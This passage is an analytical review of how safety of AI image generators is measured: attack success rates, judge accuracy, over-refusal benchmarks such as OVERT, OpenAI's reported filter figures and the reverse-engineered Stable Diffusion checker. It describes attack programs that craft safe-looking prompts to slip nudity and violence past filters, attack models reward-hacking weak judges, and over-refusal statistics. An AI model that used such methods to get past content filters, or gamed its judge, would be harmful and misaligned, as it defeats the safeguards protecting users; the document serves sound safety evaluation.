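|---|---|
| Harmful pictures among all attempts | 5% |
| Harmful pictures among returned pictures | 10% |
| Prompts with at least one harmful picture | 5% to 15% |

The rate per prompt depends on how the 15 harmful pictures are distributed. It is 5% if five prompts produce a harmful picture all three times, and 15% if 15 prompts produce one each.

Under the formula given earlier for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, an independent chance of p = 5% per attempt rises to about 14% over k = 3 attempts, 46% over 12 and 79% over 30. A study that allows 30 attempts per prompt can therefore report a rate almost 16 times as high as one that allows a single attempt, even with the same generator and prompts.

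Real prompts vary in how likely they are to succeed. If one prompt in 20 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is again 5%, and it stays at 5% over three tries. For a given average p, the formula gives the highest possible rate over several independent tries, and any variation between prompts makes the actual rate lower.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed this unevenness in language models. They ran 100 harmful prompts many times while varying the setting that controls the randomness of the answers. The average success rate for one attempt hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the spread of success chances across prompts changed a lot. Two systems with the same success rate for one attempt may therefore have quite different rates over ten attempts.

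They argue that two attack success rates are comparable only under two conditions. First, both must estimate the same kind of quantity. Studies of attacks often mix different numbers of attempts, which is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Second, both measurements must be accurate, which depends largely on the judge, since its verdict only approximates whether the output breaks the policy.

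### Testing the judges

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested how good these approximations are for pictures. Their program, RISE, writes safe-looking prompts and uses the judge's scores to improve its approach. The researchers first collected human labels for about 1,300 pictures from several generators. Annotators sorted the pictures into three categories (no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation), and only explicit violations counted as harmful.

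They then compared these labels with the verdicts of judges from earlier attack studies and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's multimodal language model. Gemini received detailed written criteria and scored each picture from 0 to 1, with a score of at least 0.7 counting as a violation. The table shows precision / recall for nudity, in percent.

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
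| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 / 70 | 56 / 91 | 68 / 71 |
| InternVL2 | 35 / 79 | 29 / 95 | 33 / 95 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25 / 11 | 28 / 77 | 63 / 57 |
| Q16 | 27 / 57 | 22 / 9 | 80 / 19 |
| NudeNet | 67 / 8 | 17 / 5 | 71 / 24 |

InternVL2, a multimodal language model, found most of the violations but also flagged nearly everything else. People had labelled 21 of the 64 pictures from GPT Image 2 as explicit, so flagging every picture would have given a precision of 33%, the same as InternVL2's. NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged too few pictures. On DALL·E 3, about two thirds of the pictures it flagged were violations, but it found only about 4 of the 53 violations.

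NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, with a precision of 88% and a recall of 55%. The pictures that get past a strict service are probably less blatant, so a simple detector has more trouble recognising them. A detector that works well on images from an unprotected model may be nearly useless on images from a well-protected one.

Gemini is clearly the best judge in the table, but the comparison somewhat favours it. The researchers used Gemini's scores to choose which pictures to label for the main nudity set, and took extra pictures from the high-scoring group. The violations Gemini misses are among the lower-scoring pictures, so this sampling probably makes its recall higher than it would be on a random sample. The samples are also small.

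### Earlier attacks with a better judge

Three earlier programs train a language model to write attack prompts and reward it when a judge flags the resulting picture. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran versions of all three with the kind of judge those programs usually use, then rescored the same pictures with Gemini.

| Program | Generator | Success with usual judge | Success with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
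| Curiosity | open-weight FLUX.2 | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI-style | open-weight FLUX.2 | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 pictures (0.3%) |

Both judges scored the same pictures, so the drop can only come from the difference in judging. The programs had learned to get high scores from a weak judge instead of producing real violations, a problem known as reward hacking.

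The RPG-RT row exaggerates the drop because it compares a share of prompts with a share of pictures. Three pictures can come from at most three of the 33 prompts, so the rate per prompt fell from 52% to 9% or less, not to 0.3%. Counting pictures instead of prompts also lowers the FGPI-style program's success rate, but by less, from 6.7% to 2.9%.

Gemini also made a better training signal. Using its scores as the reward raised RPG-RT's rate on DALL·E 3 from 0.3% to 1.7% of pictures. The other two programs also improved, but failed completely when the researchers tightened the filter.

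The researchers also repeated three attacks that reword existing prompts. On older open-weight models, these succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, close to the published figures. On DALL·E 3, all three scored zero, even with the attacks' original judges, so a stricter judge cannot explain the result. The attacks may have stopped working because OpenAI improved its filters, or they may never have worked well on DALL·E 3.

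### RISE's success rates

RISE tries each prompt three times and counts the prompt as a success if at least one of the images is a violation. It first uses 2,500 image requests to look for approaches that work, then another 1,500 on the five best. The table gives the nudity results as shares of prompts.

| Generator | Flagged by Gemini, second stage | Confirmed by people, second stage | Confirmed by people, first stage |
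|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT Image 2 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

For DALL·E 3, 1,500 requests at three per prompt cover at most 500 prompts. The exact percentages in the paper fit, for example, 495 prompts, of which Gemini flagged 121 and people confirmed 66. On that count, only 55% of Gemini's flags were correct, compared with 67% in the earlier test, perhaps because RISE had been searching for whatever raised Gemini's score and found some cases that Gemini misjudges.

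The paper describes human review only for the flagged pictures. Gemini found only 70% of the violations in the labelled DALL·E 3 sample, so some unflagged prompts probably succeeded too. The 13.3% rate is therefore a minimum under the paper's definition of a violation. If Gemini's recall was the same for prompts as for pictures, the real rate would be about 19% (13.3 / 0.70). The same rough correction gives about 10% for Nano Banana 2 and 5% for GPT Image 2.

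The second-stage rates also don't count the earlier attempts used to find the five best approaches. Across both stages, about 8% of the DALL·E 3 prompts led to a confirmed violation. If all prompts had the same chance of success, DALL·E 3's second-stage rate of 13.3% over three tries would be 4.7% per picture, and GPT Image 2's 3.3% would be 1.1%.

Leonardo.ai had a confirmed rate of 40.1% in the first stage alone, far higher than the three stricter services.

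### Violence, self-injury, hate and suicide

In the other four categories, Gemini flagged too many pictures for people to review all of them. Kharlapenko and colleagues instead multiplied the share of flagged prompts by Gemini's precision on a labelled sample. For example, Gemini flagged 38.1% of the violence prompts on GPT Image 2 with a precision of 50%, which gives an adjusted rate of 19.1%.

The table shows the adjusted rates. The one exception is self-injury on DALL·E 3, where people checked all the flagged pictures. The last column shows how well annotators agreed on pictures from DALL·E 3, measured by Fleiss' kappa:

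κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 2 | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% | 0.38 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% | 0.37 |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% | 0.24 |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 0.34 |

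For nudity, κ was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the generator. The lower values mean that people often disagreed about what they saw, such as whether a red liquid was blood. Gemini's accuracy is measured against these people's labels, so part of its apparent error is disagreement between them.

GPT Image 2 had the lowest nudity rate of the three generators but an adjusted rate of 31% for hate. A service can therefore be well protected against nudity and still produce many other harmful pictures. Small differences in the table are not reliable, however. For hate and suicide on the two newer generators, the precision comes from one annotator's labels of about 30 high-scoring pictures. With a sample that small, a measured precision of 60% is compatible with a true value from about 42% to 75%.

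The DALL·E 3 column is also hard to compare with the others because GPT-4.1 wrote its prompts for self-injury and violence. The researchers switched models for those two categories after prompts from the language model used elsewhere produced too few violations on DALL·E 3.

If the labels are right, the adjusted rates are probably more often too low than too high, for two reasons. First, the adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add the violations that Gemini missed. For self-injury on Nano Banana 2, Gemini found only 58% of the violations in the labelled sample, so the real rate could be well above 47%. Second, the adjustment applies a precision for single pictures to prompts with up to three flagged pictures. If two flagged pictures each have an independent 50% chance of being a real violation, the chance that at least one is real is 75%.

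### How far to trust the figures

The strict criteria count borderline pictures as harmless, so a company that prohibits suggestive pictures would count more successes for both RISE and the older attacks. This strictness explains some of the fall in the older programs' scores, but not all of it, since InternVL2's flags on GPT Image 2 were hardly more informative than flagging every picture.

The annotators were members of the research team, and the paper doesn't describe any attempt to hide from them which method had produced a picture. Their labels determined the scores of both their own program and its rivals, and they worked without detailed written rules. Six other multimodal models reached F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.79 against these labels on 582 pictures with sexual content. These scores suggest that the labels follow a recognisable standard, but independent annotators would be a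 better test.

White Circle has a commercial interest in the results. Nolan (2026), in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*, reports that the company sells software that checks the inputs and outputs of other companies' AI models. Evidence that built-in safeguards let harmful content through helps sell such a product. White Circle's investors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Hugging Face, so it also has ties to some of the companies whose models it tests.

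The researchers acknowledge that their reproductions of earlier attacks are best-effort versions. RPG-RT's original test prompts were not public, so they chose 33 others. FGPI's code and training data were not public either, so they built an imitation from the published description and tested it on FLUX.2. The original FGPI paper reports a success rate of 85.7% on DALL·E 3. The low score on FLUX.2 shows how easily a weak judge could have inflated that figure, but it doesn't refute it, because the generators differ.

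Companies keep changing their filters, so even an exact rerun of an old attack can't show whether its published success rate was right at the time. The scores of zero on DALL·E 3 show that these attacks failed when White Circle tried them. The evidence against the judges is stronger because it comes from comparing two verdicts on the same pictures.

Outsiders will be able to repeat only part of the work. White Circle plans to release its code and its criteria for nudity, violence and self-injury. It is withholding the successful prompts and approaches, as well as the criteria for hate and suicide, to prevent misuse. OpenAI has also retired DALL·E 3, so nobody can check the highest of the three nudity rates on OpenAI's own service.

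## How rejection and attack success move together

A service can reduce harmful output by rejecting more requests or by drawing safer pictures. With R for the rejection rate, h for the harmful share of the returned pictures and H for the harmful-output rate, the relation given earlier for one picture per prompt is

H = (1 − R) × h

Since h is never more than 1, H is never more than 1 − R. A service that rejects 90% of a set of prompts can produce harmful pictures for at most 10% of them.

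The actual harmful-output rate can be far below this limit. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, the Sunburst model blocked 21.9% of the prompts, so the limit was 78.1%. The measured rate was 1.09%, because only about 1.4% of the pictures the model returned were unsafe. GPT Image 2 came close to the limit in *FVH-Bench*, where it rejected few requests and drew harmful pictures for nearly all the others.

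The limit applies only to the prompts on which R was measured. The DALL·E 3 API rejected 98.5% of the openly sexual prompts in Cheng and colleagues' OVERT benchmark, so at most 1.5% of those prompts could produce a harmful picture. The human-confirmed attack success rate for nudity on DALL·E 3 was higher, at 13.3% over three tries, or roughly 4.7% per picture, because the attack used safe-looking prompts that the filter was less likely to reject.

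A small share of disguised requests can therefore produce many of the harmful pictures. OVERT's judges found a harmful picture for 0.5% of the openly sexual prompts. If one harmful request in ten were disguised, and disguised requests succeeded 4.7% of the time while open ones succeeded 0.5% of the time, the disguised requests would produce about half of all the harmful pictures (0.1 × 4.7% compared with 0.9 × 0.5%).

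### One threshold, two kinds of error

A filter scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap in the middle of the range. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks more harmful requests and more harmless ones.

Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and harmful scores follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A better filter separates the curves further, with harmful scores centred on 3.

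| Filter | Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Original | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Original | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Better | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

As the original filter's threshold drops, it blocks more and more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. If 5% of requests are harmful, the ratio is about 12 to 1 when the threshold drops from 1.5 to 1.0, and about 31 to 1 when it drops from 1.0 to 0.5. At a threshold of 1.5, the better filter catches more harmful requests than the original does at 1.0 and blocks fewer harmless ones.

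Developers sometimes choose a strict threshold. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation in March 2025, it did not allow edits to uploaded photographs of children. It used a classifier to recognise these photographs and tuned it to label unclear cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but 20% of the pictures it put in that category didn't belong there. Some young-looking adults presumably could not edit photographs of themselves.

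A change of policy, by contrast, changes which requests should be rejected. OpenAI tried to prevent DALL·E from drawing any public figure, but allowed adult public figures with GPT-4o. Rejecting a request for a portrait of a president was therefore correct under the old policy and wrong under the new one, without any change in the filter's accuracy.

### How OVERT was built

To measure both kinds of error, Cheng and colleagues needed harmless prompts that a crude filter would reject and harmful prompts on the same subjects. They started with harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, taken from WildGuardMix, a collection of chatbot prompts. GPT-4o sorted these into nine categories. For seven of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the questions into image requests and wrote variations. Gemini wrote new prompts for the other two categories because the source prompts on violence were too mild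 and many of those on discrimination were about unicorns or other invented groups.

Gemini then removed any prompts it classified as harmful, and another program removed near-duplicates. Finally, the researchers ran each remaining prompt eight times on Chameleon-7B, an open-weight model that can refuse in words, and kept the 4,600 that it refused often enough.

The main test used 200 randomly chosen prompts from each category, 1,800 in all. Gemini rewrote each prompt into a harmful version with as few changes as possible. For example, a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger became a photograph of a murder scene. After filtering, 1,785 harmful prompts remained.

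The labels are fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 prompts per category and found that between 92.6% and 100% of those Gemini had labeled harmless were harmless. In a sample of 200 harmful prompts, they considered 4.5% harmless. The harmful prompts are described as ordinary harmful requests, but they are less blunt than that suggests, because Gemini was instructed to use indirect wording that wouldn't set off filters. Blunter requests would probably have produced more rejections.

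OVERT's default policy also allows crime in video games and the educational use of copyrighted characters, so a provider that forbids either will appear overcautious. Cheng and colleagues show that changing a line or two in Gemini's instructions produces a prompt set for a stricter policy, such as one that permits only the works of dead authors. The published rates all use the default policy.

### What the five systems rejected

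The researchers tested Imagen 3, FLUX1.1-Pro, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and DALL·E 3 both through the API and in ChatGPT. They set FLUX1.1-Pro to its lowest safety tolerance. For the ChatGPT version, they used only 100 prompts per category because they had to check it by hand. The table gives averages over the nine categories. The last two columns follow from the published rates and the formula above.

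| System | Harmless prompts rejected | Harmful prompts rejected | Safe response rate | Harmful-output rate | Harmful share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 74% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% | 32.6% | 76% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 83% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% | 42.5% | 83% |
| SD 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 80.5% | 83% |

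The share of generated images that are harmful hardly varies between models, so nearly all the difference in harmful output comes from rejections. *FVH-Bench* found the opposite because its models rejected almost nothing and differed mainly in how well they generated images.

The measured rates of harmful output depend heavily on whether the judges see the prompts. Three AI models judged each picture together with its prompt and decided by majority vote. The researchers included the prompt because a privacy violation or an insult may only be recognizable when the viewer knows what the user asked for. When they withheld the prompts, the harmful-output rate of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large fell from 80.5% to 29.3%, and that of the DALL·E 3 API from 32.6% to 10.1%. Showing the judges a harmful prompt may lead them to label an innocent picture as harmful, while withholding it may cause them to miss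 harm, so the true rates probably lie in between.

The two versions of DALL·E 3 seem to use the same filter with different thresholds. The ChatGPT version rejected more harmful prompts than the API version, but also nearly three times as many harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied a stricter policy to the same filters in ChatGPT because the app has a broader audience. The DALL·E 3 API seems to have a better filter than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro, since it rejected more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than either.

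The averages hide large differences between topics. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless prompts rejected, then the percentage of harmful prompts rejected.

| Category | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | DALL·E 3, API | FLUX1.1-Pro | Imagen 3 | SD 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 88 / 93 | 8 / 55 | 15 / 10 | 36 / 59 | 0 / 0 |
| Privacy of organisations | 91 / 94 | 22 / 77 | 3 / 5 | 18 / 33 | 1 / 1 |
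| Copyright | 47 / 72 | 6 / 35 | 3 / 12 | 10 / 15 | 1 / 0 |
| Discrimination | 28 / 60 | 11 / 16 | 35 / 59 | 13 / 23 | 0 / 1 |
| Self-harm | 10 / 57 | 9 / 74 | 35 / 92 | 18 / 54 | 4 / 6 |
| Sexual content | 37 / 100 | 34 / 99 | 62 / 100 | 68 / 100 | 8 / 17 |
| Illegal activities | 74 / 67 | 43 / 49 | 73 / 58 | 48 / 59 | 2 / 0 |
| Unethical and unsafe actions | 57 / 75 | 20 / 58 | 13 / 58 | 20 / 35 | 3 / 2 |
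| Violence | 34 / 69 | 15 / 54 | 87 / 97 | 33 / 60 | 2 / 2 |

FLUX1.1-Pro relies on an image checker for sexual, violent and similar content. It stopped 97% of the harmful violence prompts, but also 87% of the harmless ones, and it let most privacy and copyright violations through. The ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 rejected nearly every prompt about privacy, harmful or not, which would look like excellent protection in a test that used only harmful prompts.

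All these systems are dated. OpenAI released Images 2.6, several generations after DALL·E 3, on November 4, 2026. OVERT also excludes disguised prompts, so its rejection rates can't be used to set an upper limit on attack success.

### What the correlation of 0.898 means

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between over-refusal and safety, and call the trade-off fundamental. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order. The accompanying figure plots the rejection rate on harmless prompts and the safe response rate on harmful ones. It has 20 points, one for each of the five systems in each of four broad topic groups: privacy, copyright, discrimination, and the remaining five categories combined.

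So the correlation compares combinations of system and topic, not whole systems. Recalculated from the published rates, it is about 0.91 for the 20 points, with the categories weighted equally, and 0.83 for all 45 combinations of system and category. A different weighting may explain the small gap between 0.91 and 0.898. For the averages of the five systems, the correlation is only 0.70. It falls to 0.40 without Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which rejects almost nothing, though four systems are too few for a firm estimate.

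Part of the correlation also comes from how the safe response rate is defined. It counts every rejection of a harmful prompt as safe, so systems that rejected prompts at random, each at a different rate, would show much the same correlation. The correlation does show that strict filters in 2025 usually rejected many difficult harmless prompts, but the DALL·E 3 API is evidence that strict filters don't have to.

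### More rejections for the harmless version

In the illegal activities category, two systems rejected harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. FLUX1.1-Pro rejected 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT rejected 74% and 67%. In one pair of prompts, a request to design a video game scene about heroin smuggling failed, while a request for a realistic scene of people planning such smuggling succeeded. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign of critical flaws in the filters.

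Prompt selection may explain some of this. In five categories, a harmless prompt was apparently kept if Chameleon refused it even one time in eight. In illegal activities, it was kept only if Chameleon refused it every time. The harmful versions did not have to pass this test. The harmless prompts in the comparison are therefore unusually provocative.

The harmful versions may also produce harmless-looking images. An image checker, the safeguard FLUX1.1-Pro relies on, is unlikely to flag a picture of a few people bent over a map. With only 100 prompts on each side, the seven-point gap for ChatGPT could be due to chance, but the gap for FLUX1.1-Pro is too large for that.

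### If 5% of requests are harmful

The precision of a service's rejections also depends on how common harmful requests are. If a share p of requests is harmful, and the filter rejects a share r of those and a share f of the harmless ones, the correct share of all rejections is

p·r / [p·r + (1 − p)·f]

Suppose that the DALL·E 3 API receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 are harmful, and rejects both kinds at its OVERT rates.

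| Requests | Number | Rejection rate | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 57.2% | 286 |
| Harmless | 9,500 | 18.5% | about 1,758 |
| All | 10,000 | 20.4% | about 2,044 |

The service rejects about 20% of all requests, and only about 14% of the requests it rejects are harmful. It also lets 214 harmful requests through. If it had the ChatGPT version's rejection rates, it would reject about 95 more harmful requests and about 3,150 more harmless ones, or about 33 harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

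This example makes the API look much worse than it would in ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues chose harmless prompts that were likely to be rejected, whereas most people ask for birthday cards and logos. If the API rejected 1% of ordinary harmless requests, it would reject 95 of the 9,500, and about 75% of its rejections would be correct. The 18.5% measures how well the filter handles difficult cases, which matters a great deal to a nurse or a crime novelist but doesn't predict the rejection rate for everyone else.

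### A loose and a strict threshold

The systems that OVERT compares differ in much more than their thresholds, but Kharlapenko and colleagues changed only the threshold. They combined the open-weight generator FLUX.2 with OpenAI's moderation service and set the image filter for sexual content to either a loose threshold of 0.85 or a strict one of 0.05. The table shows the share of pictures that Gemini scored as violations, for attack programs trained against the loose filter.

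| Attack program | Judge used in training | Loose filter (0.85) | Strict filter (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Gemini | 13.0% | 0% |
| FGPI-style | Gemini | 8.3% | 0% |
| FGPI-style | local detector | 2.9% | 0% |

Programs trained against the strict filter from the start also scored zero, because they had almost no successes to learn from. So the drop doesn't come only from the change of filter between training and testing.

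The FGPI-style tests appear to cover about 375 pictures each, so a result of zero violations is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. Other attacks also got through, and RISE itself reached an attack success rate of 2.9% in smaller runs on the strict version of this system. That figure counts prompts with three tries each, so it isn't directly comparable with the table.

The comparison is good evidence that a strict threshold stops attacks that succeed against a loose one, but the paper reports no rejection rate on harmless prompts for either threshold. A filter that blocks every picture with a sexual-content score of at least 0.05 probably also blocks some swimwear, classical nudes and medical drawings. Running the harmless half of OVERT through both settings would show how often each one rejects harmless prompts.

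### OpenAI's scores for safety and over-refusal

OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o image generation reports both how often the system allows unsafe images and how often it refuses harmless requests. It compares using only the prompt and image filters with also letting the chat model refuse before it calls the image generator. OpenAI gives no scores for the generator with every safeguard off.

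The prompts came from three sources: thousands of conversations in which outside testers tried to get past the safeguards, thousands of similar conversations written by a program, and prompts meant to reflect real use. OpenAI reports the shares without an error, which it calls "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse". The table shows the corresponding error rates.

| Prompts | Safeguards | Unsafe output | Wrongful refusal |
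|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Outside testers | filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated | filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Automated | filters and chat model | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Real-world scenarios | filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On every prompt set, letting the chat model refuse reduced unsafe output but increased wrongful refusals. If both errors are shares of the same prompts, the chat model caused about five wrongful refusals for each unsafe output it prevented on the outside testers' prompts, more than eleven on the automated prompts, and about one on the real-world prompts. The differences on the real-world prompts are small enough that rounding affects the ratio.

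The real-world row also supports the warning about OVERT. Wrongful refusals were below 1% on prompts closer to ordinary use, compared with 14% to 17% on prompts written to probe the limits. Surprisingly, the same row has the highest rate of unsafe output, although its prompts are the least adversarial of the three sets. OpenAI chose those prompts from its safety categories and doesn't say how many broke its rules, so we can't conclude that 7% of everyday requests produced a forbidden image.

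The chat model's refusals made the biggest difference for violent, abusive and hateful images. On 1,266 examples from the outside testers, unsafe output fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, while wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. The changes were much smaller for erotic content, where unsafe output fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and wrongful refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. This fits the threshold explanation if safe and unsafe requests overlap more for violence, where OpenAI says it is hard to separate gore from legitimate creative and documentary work. For instructions for illegal activities, the outside testers' prompts showed no change, but there were only 25. On 309 automated prompts, unsafe output fell from 2.8% to 2.3% and wrongful refusals rose from 2.6% to 5.2%.

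The later cards contain no score for over-refusal. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 comes closest to comparing results with the filters on and off, in the instant-mode test described earlier, but it doesn't include the number of harmless pictures the filters would have blocked.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI ran the two new models and Images 2.0 on the same prompts, all designed to produce forbidden pictures. The last column shows the share of unsafe pictures among those that users would have seen.

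| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe share of pictures shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 2.1% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.4% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 1.7% |

Both new models blocked fewer prompts than Images 2.0 without showing more unsafe pictures. In the formula, the fall in R alone would have raised H, but h also fell. The drop in blocks is statistically significant for both models, but the drop in unsafe pictures is not significant for either. For hate, Sunburst blocked 11.9% of the prompts, compared with 16.9% for Images 2.0, while the share with an unsafe picture stayed at 0.36%, apparently a single prompt.

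A better filter could produce this result, but so could a generator that draws milder pictures. OpenAI's table labels every block as a blocked unsafe generation, although a filter may also have stopped some prompts that would have produced safe pictures. The test included no harmless prompts, so the lower block rate is only indirect evidence that ordinary users face fewer wrongful rejections.

### Changing the request or the picture

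A service can avoid some rejections by rewriting prompts it would otherwise block. Cheng and colleagues tested this on harmless OVERT prompts from two categories. Gemini rewrote each prompt to sound safer, and people judged whether the meaning stayed the same. The cells give the rejection rate before and after rewriting.

| Category | Meaning preserved | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1-Pro | Imagen 3 |
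|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% | 68.0% → 50.5% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% |

Rejection rates fell in every case after the prompts were rewritten, in two cases to almost zero. The paper's statement that Imagen 3's rate stayed above 40% is true only for sexual content. But acceptance helps the user little if the rewritten prompt no longer asks for the right picture. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT accepted 63.5% of the harmless prompts in the sexual category as originally written. It accepted 93% after rewriting, but at most 66.2% were both accepted and faithful to the original, a gain of no more than 2.7 percentage points. The improvement was clear for illegal activities, where 26% were accepted as written and between 41% and 44% were accepted with their meaning intact after rewriting.

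The test used only harmless prompts. If the rewriting also got harmful requests past the filter and the resulting images were still harmful, it would have the same effect as loosening the filter's threshold.

Another approach is to leave the prompt unchanged and edit the finished picture if it is unsafe, instead of blocking it. *SafeEditor* (2025) does this with a multimodal language model. In the paper's tests, the model wrongly rejected fewer harmless requests than common prompt and image filters. It also balanced safety and faithfulness to the prompt better than PromptGuard, which the paper finds too cautious, and SAFREE, which keeps more of the requested content but is less safe.

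Editing has an advantage over filters partly because a system that edits pictures has less need to reject anything. As with steering, an over-refusal rate doesn't count the harmless pictures that the editing spoils.

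## Open-weight models and removable safety checkers

Rejections limit harm only if someone runs the filter, and anyone who has an open-weight model's weights can choose not to. When a private user runs the generator without filters, the rejection rate R is zero and the harmful-output rate equals h, the harmful share of the generated pictures. The checker released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 was optional, and outside researchers have examined it more closely than any other.

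### Stable Diffusion's original checker

The developers published the checker's code but didn't document what it blocks. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reconstructed how it works in version 1.4:

1. The generator finishes a picture.
2. CLIP's image encoder converts the picture into a vector z of 768 numbers.
3. The checker measures how similar z is to each of 17 stored vectors. Each one represents a forbidden concept, and the developers made it by running a word or short phrase through CLIP's text encoder.
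4. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept, the program blacks out the picture.

Since CLIP gives matching pictures and captions similar vectors, the checker can use cosine similarity:

cos(z, c) = z·c / (‖z‖ ‖c‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The 17 thresholds τ lie between 0.18 and 0.22, which is stricter than it sounds because even a picture and its own caption rarely have a high similarity in CLIP.

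Three more stored vectors represent young children. They can't block a picture by themselves, but if z is close enough to one of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. The full rule is therefore

block if cos(z, cᵢ) > τᵢ − a for any i

where a is 0.01 for pictures that resemble one of the child vectors and 0 for all others. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix swaps the two values.) Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to "nude", which has a threshold of 0.19. The checker would normally let it through, but would block it if it also resembled "young child".

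The public files contained the vectors without the phrases behind them. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers ran long word lists through the same text encoder, looked for matching vectors and recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly. They later found the other two in a list published by LAION, the organisation that compiled Stable Diffusion's training data.

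All 17 phrases concerned nudity or sex, so the checker did not filter violence or gore. It passed violent pictures of children too, because the child vectors only made it stricter about sexual content. It also placed no limits on realistic pictures of real people.

The checker also made mistakes with sexual content. A single vector summarises the whole picture, so the checker can miss nudity that fills only part of it. CLIP's associations also caused false alarms. The checker blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. The researchers picked a few prompts by hand, so these results don't give a general error rate.

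Stability AI released the model to the public 12 days after announcing a version for researchers. The checker was added to the code only three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues argue that the missing documentation did damage because people who built apps on the model couldn't know that they needed a separate filter for violence. They also expect careful selection of training data to prevent more misuse than any filter on the output. Two years later, *DiffGuard* (2024) still described this checker as the only open-source one meant for diffusion models and criticised its lack of documentation.

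### Why attack success loses its meaning

A closed service runs its checker between the generator and the user, so the user receives only the pictures that pass. When the model runs on the user's own computer, the picture is already there when the checker examines it. The checker can block the picture only if the program running the model acts on the result, and the user chooses that program. Some users may go without a checker unintentionally, because the program they install doesn't include one.

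If a model has no safeguards, a user can ask for a prohibited image directly. The useful measure is then the harmful-output rate on explicit prompts, not the attack success rate.

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such figures for five recent open-weight models. Two of them, Z-Image-Turbo and Qwen-Image-2512, come from Alibaba, where the researchers work. The others are HunyuanImage-2.1 from Tencent, FLUX.2 klein from the German company Black Forest Labs, and InternVL-U.

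The researchers collected pictures from the internet and had a multimodal language model write a prompt describing each one, in English and Chinese. They then generated one picture per prompt without any guardrail, and another Alibaba model judged the results. The table shows the share of prompts that produced a harmful picture, for these plain descriptions and for two older sets of attack prompts, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion.

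| Generator | Sexual, plain description | Sexual, Ring-A-Bell | Sexual, MMA-Diffusion | Gore, plain description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 64.1% | 50.0% | 11.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 51.7% | 44.8% | 2.7% | 90.3% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 76.9% | 60.3% | 25.5% | 91.0% |
| FLUX.2 klein base 9B | 30.5% | 52.8% | 1.2% | 88.8% |
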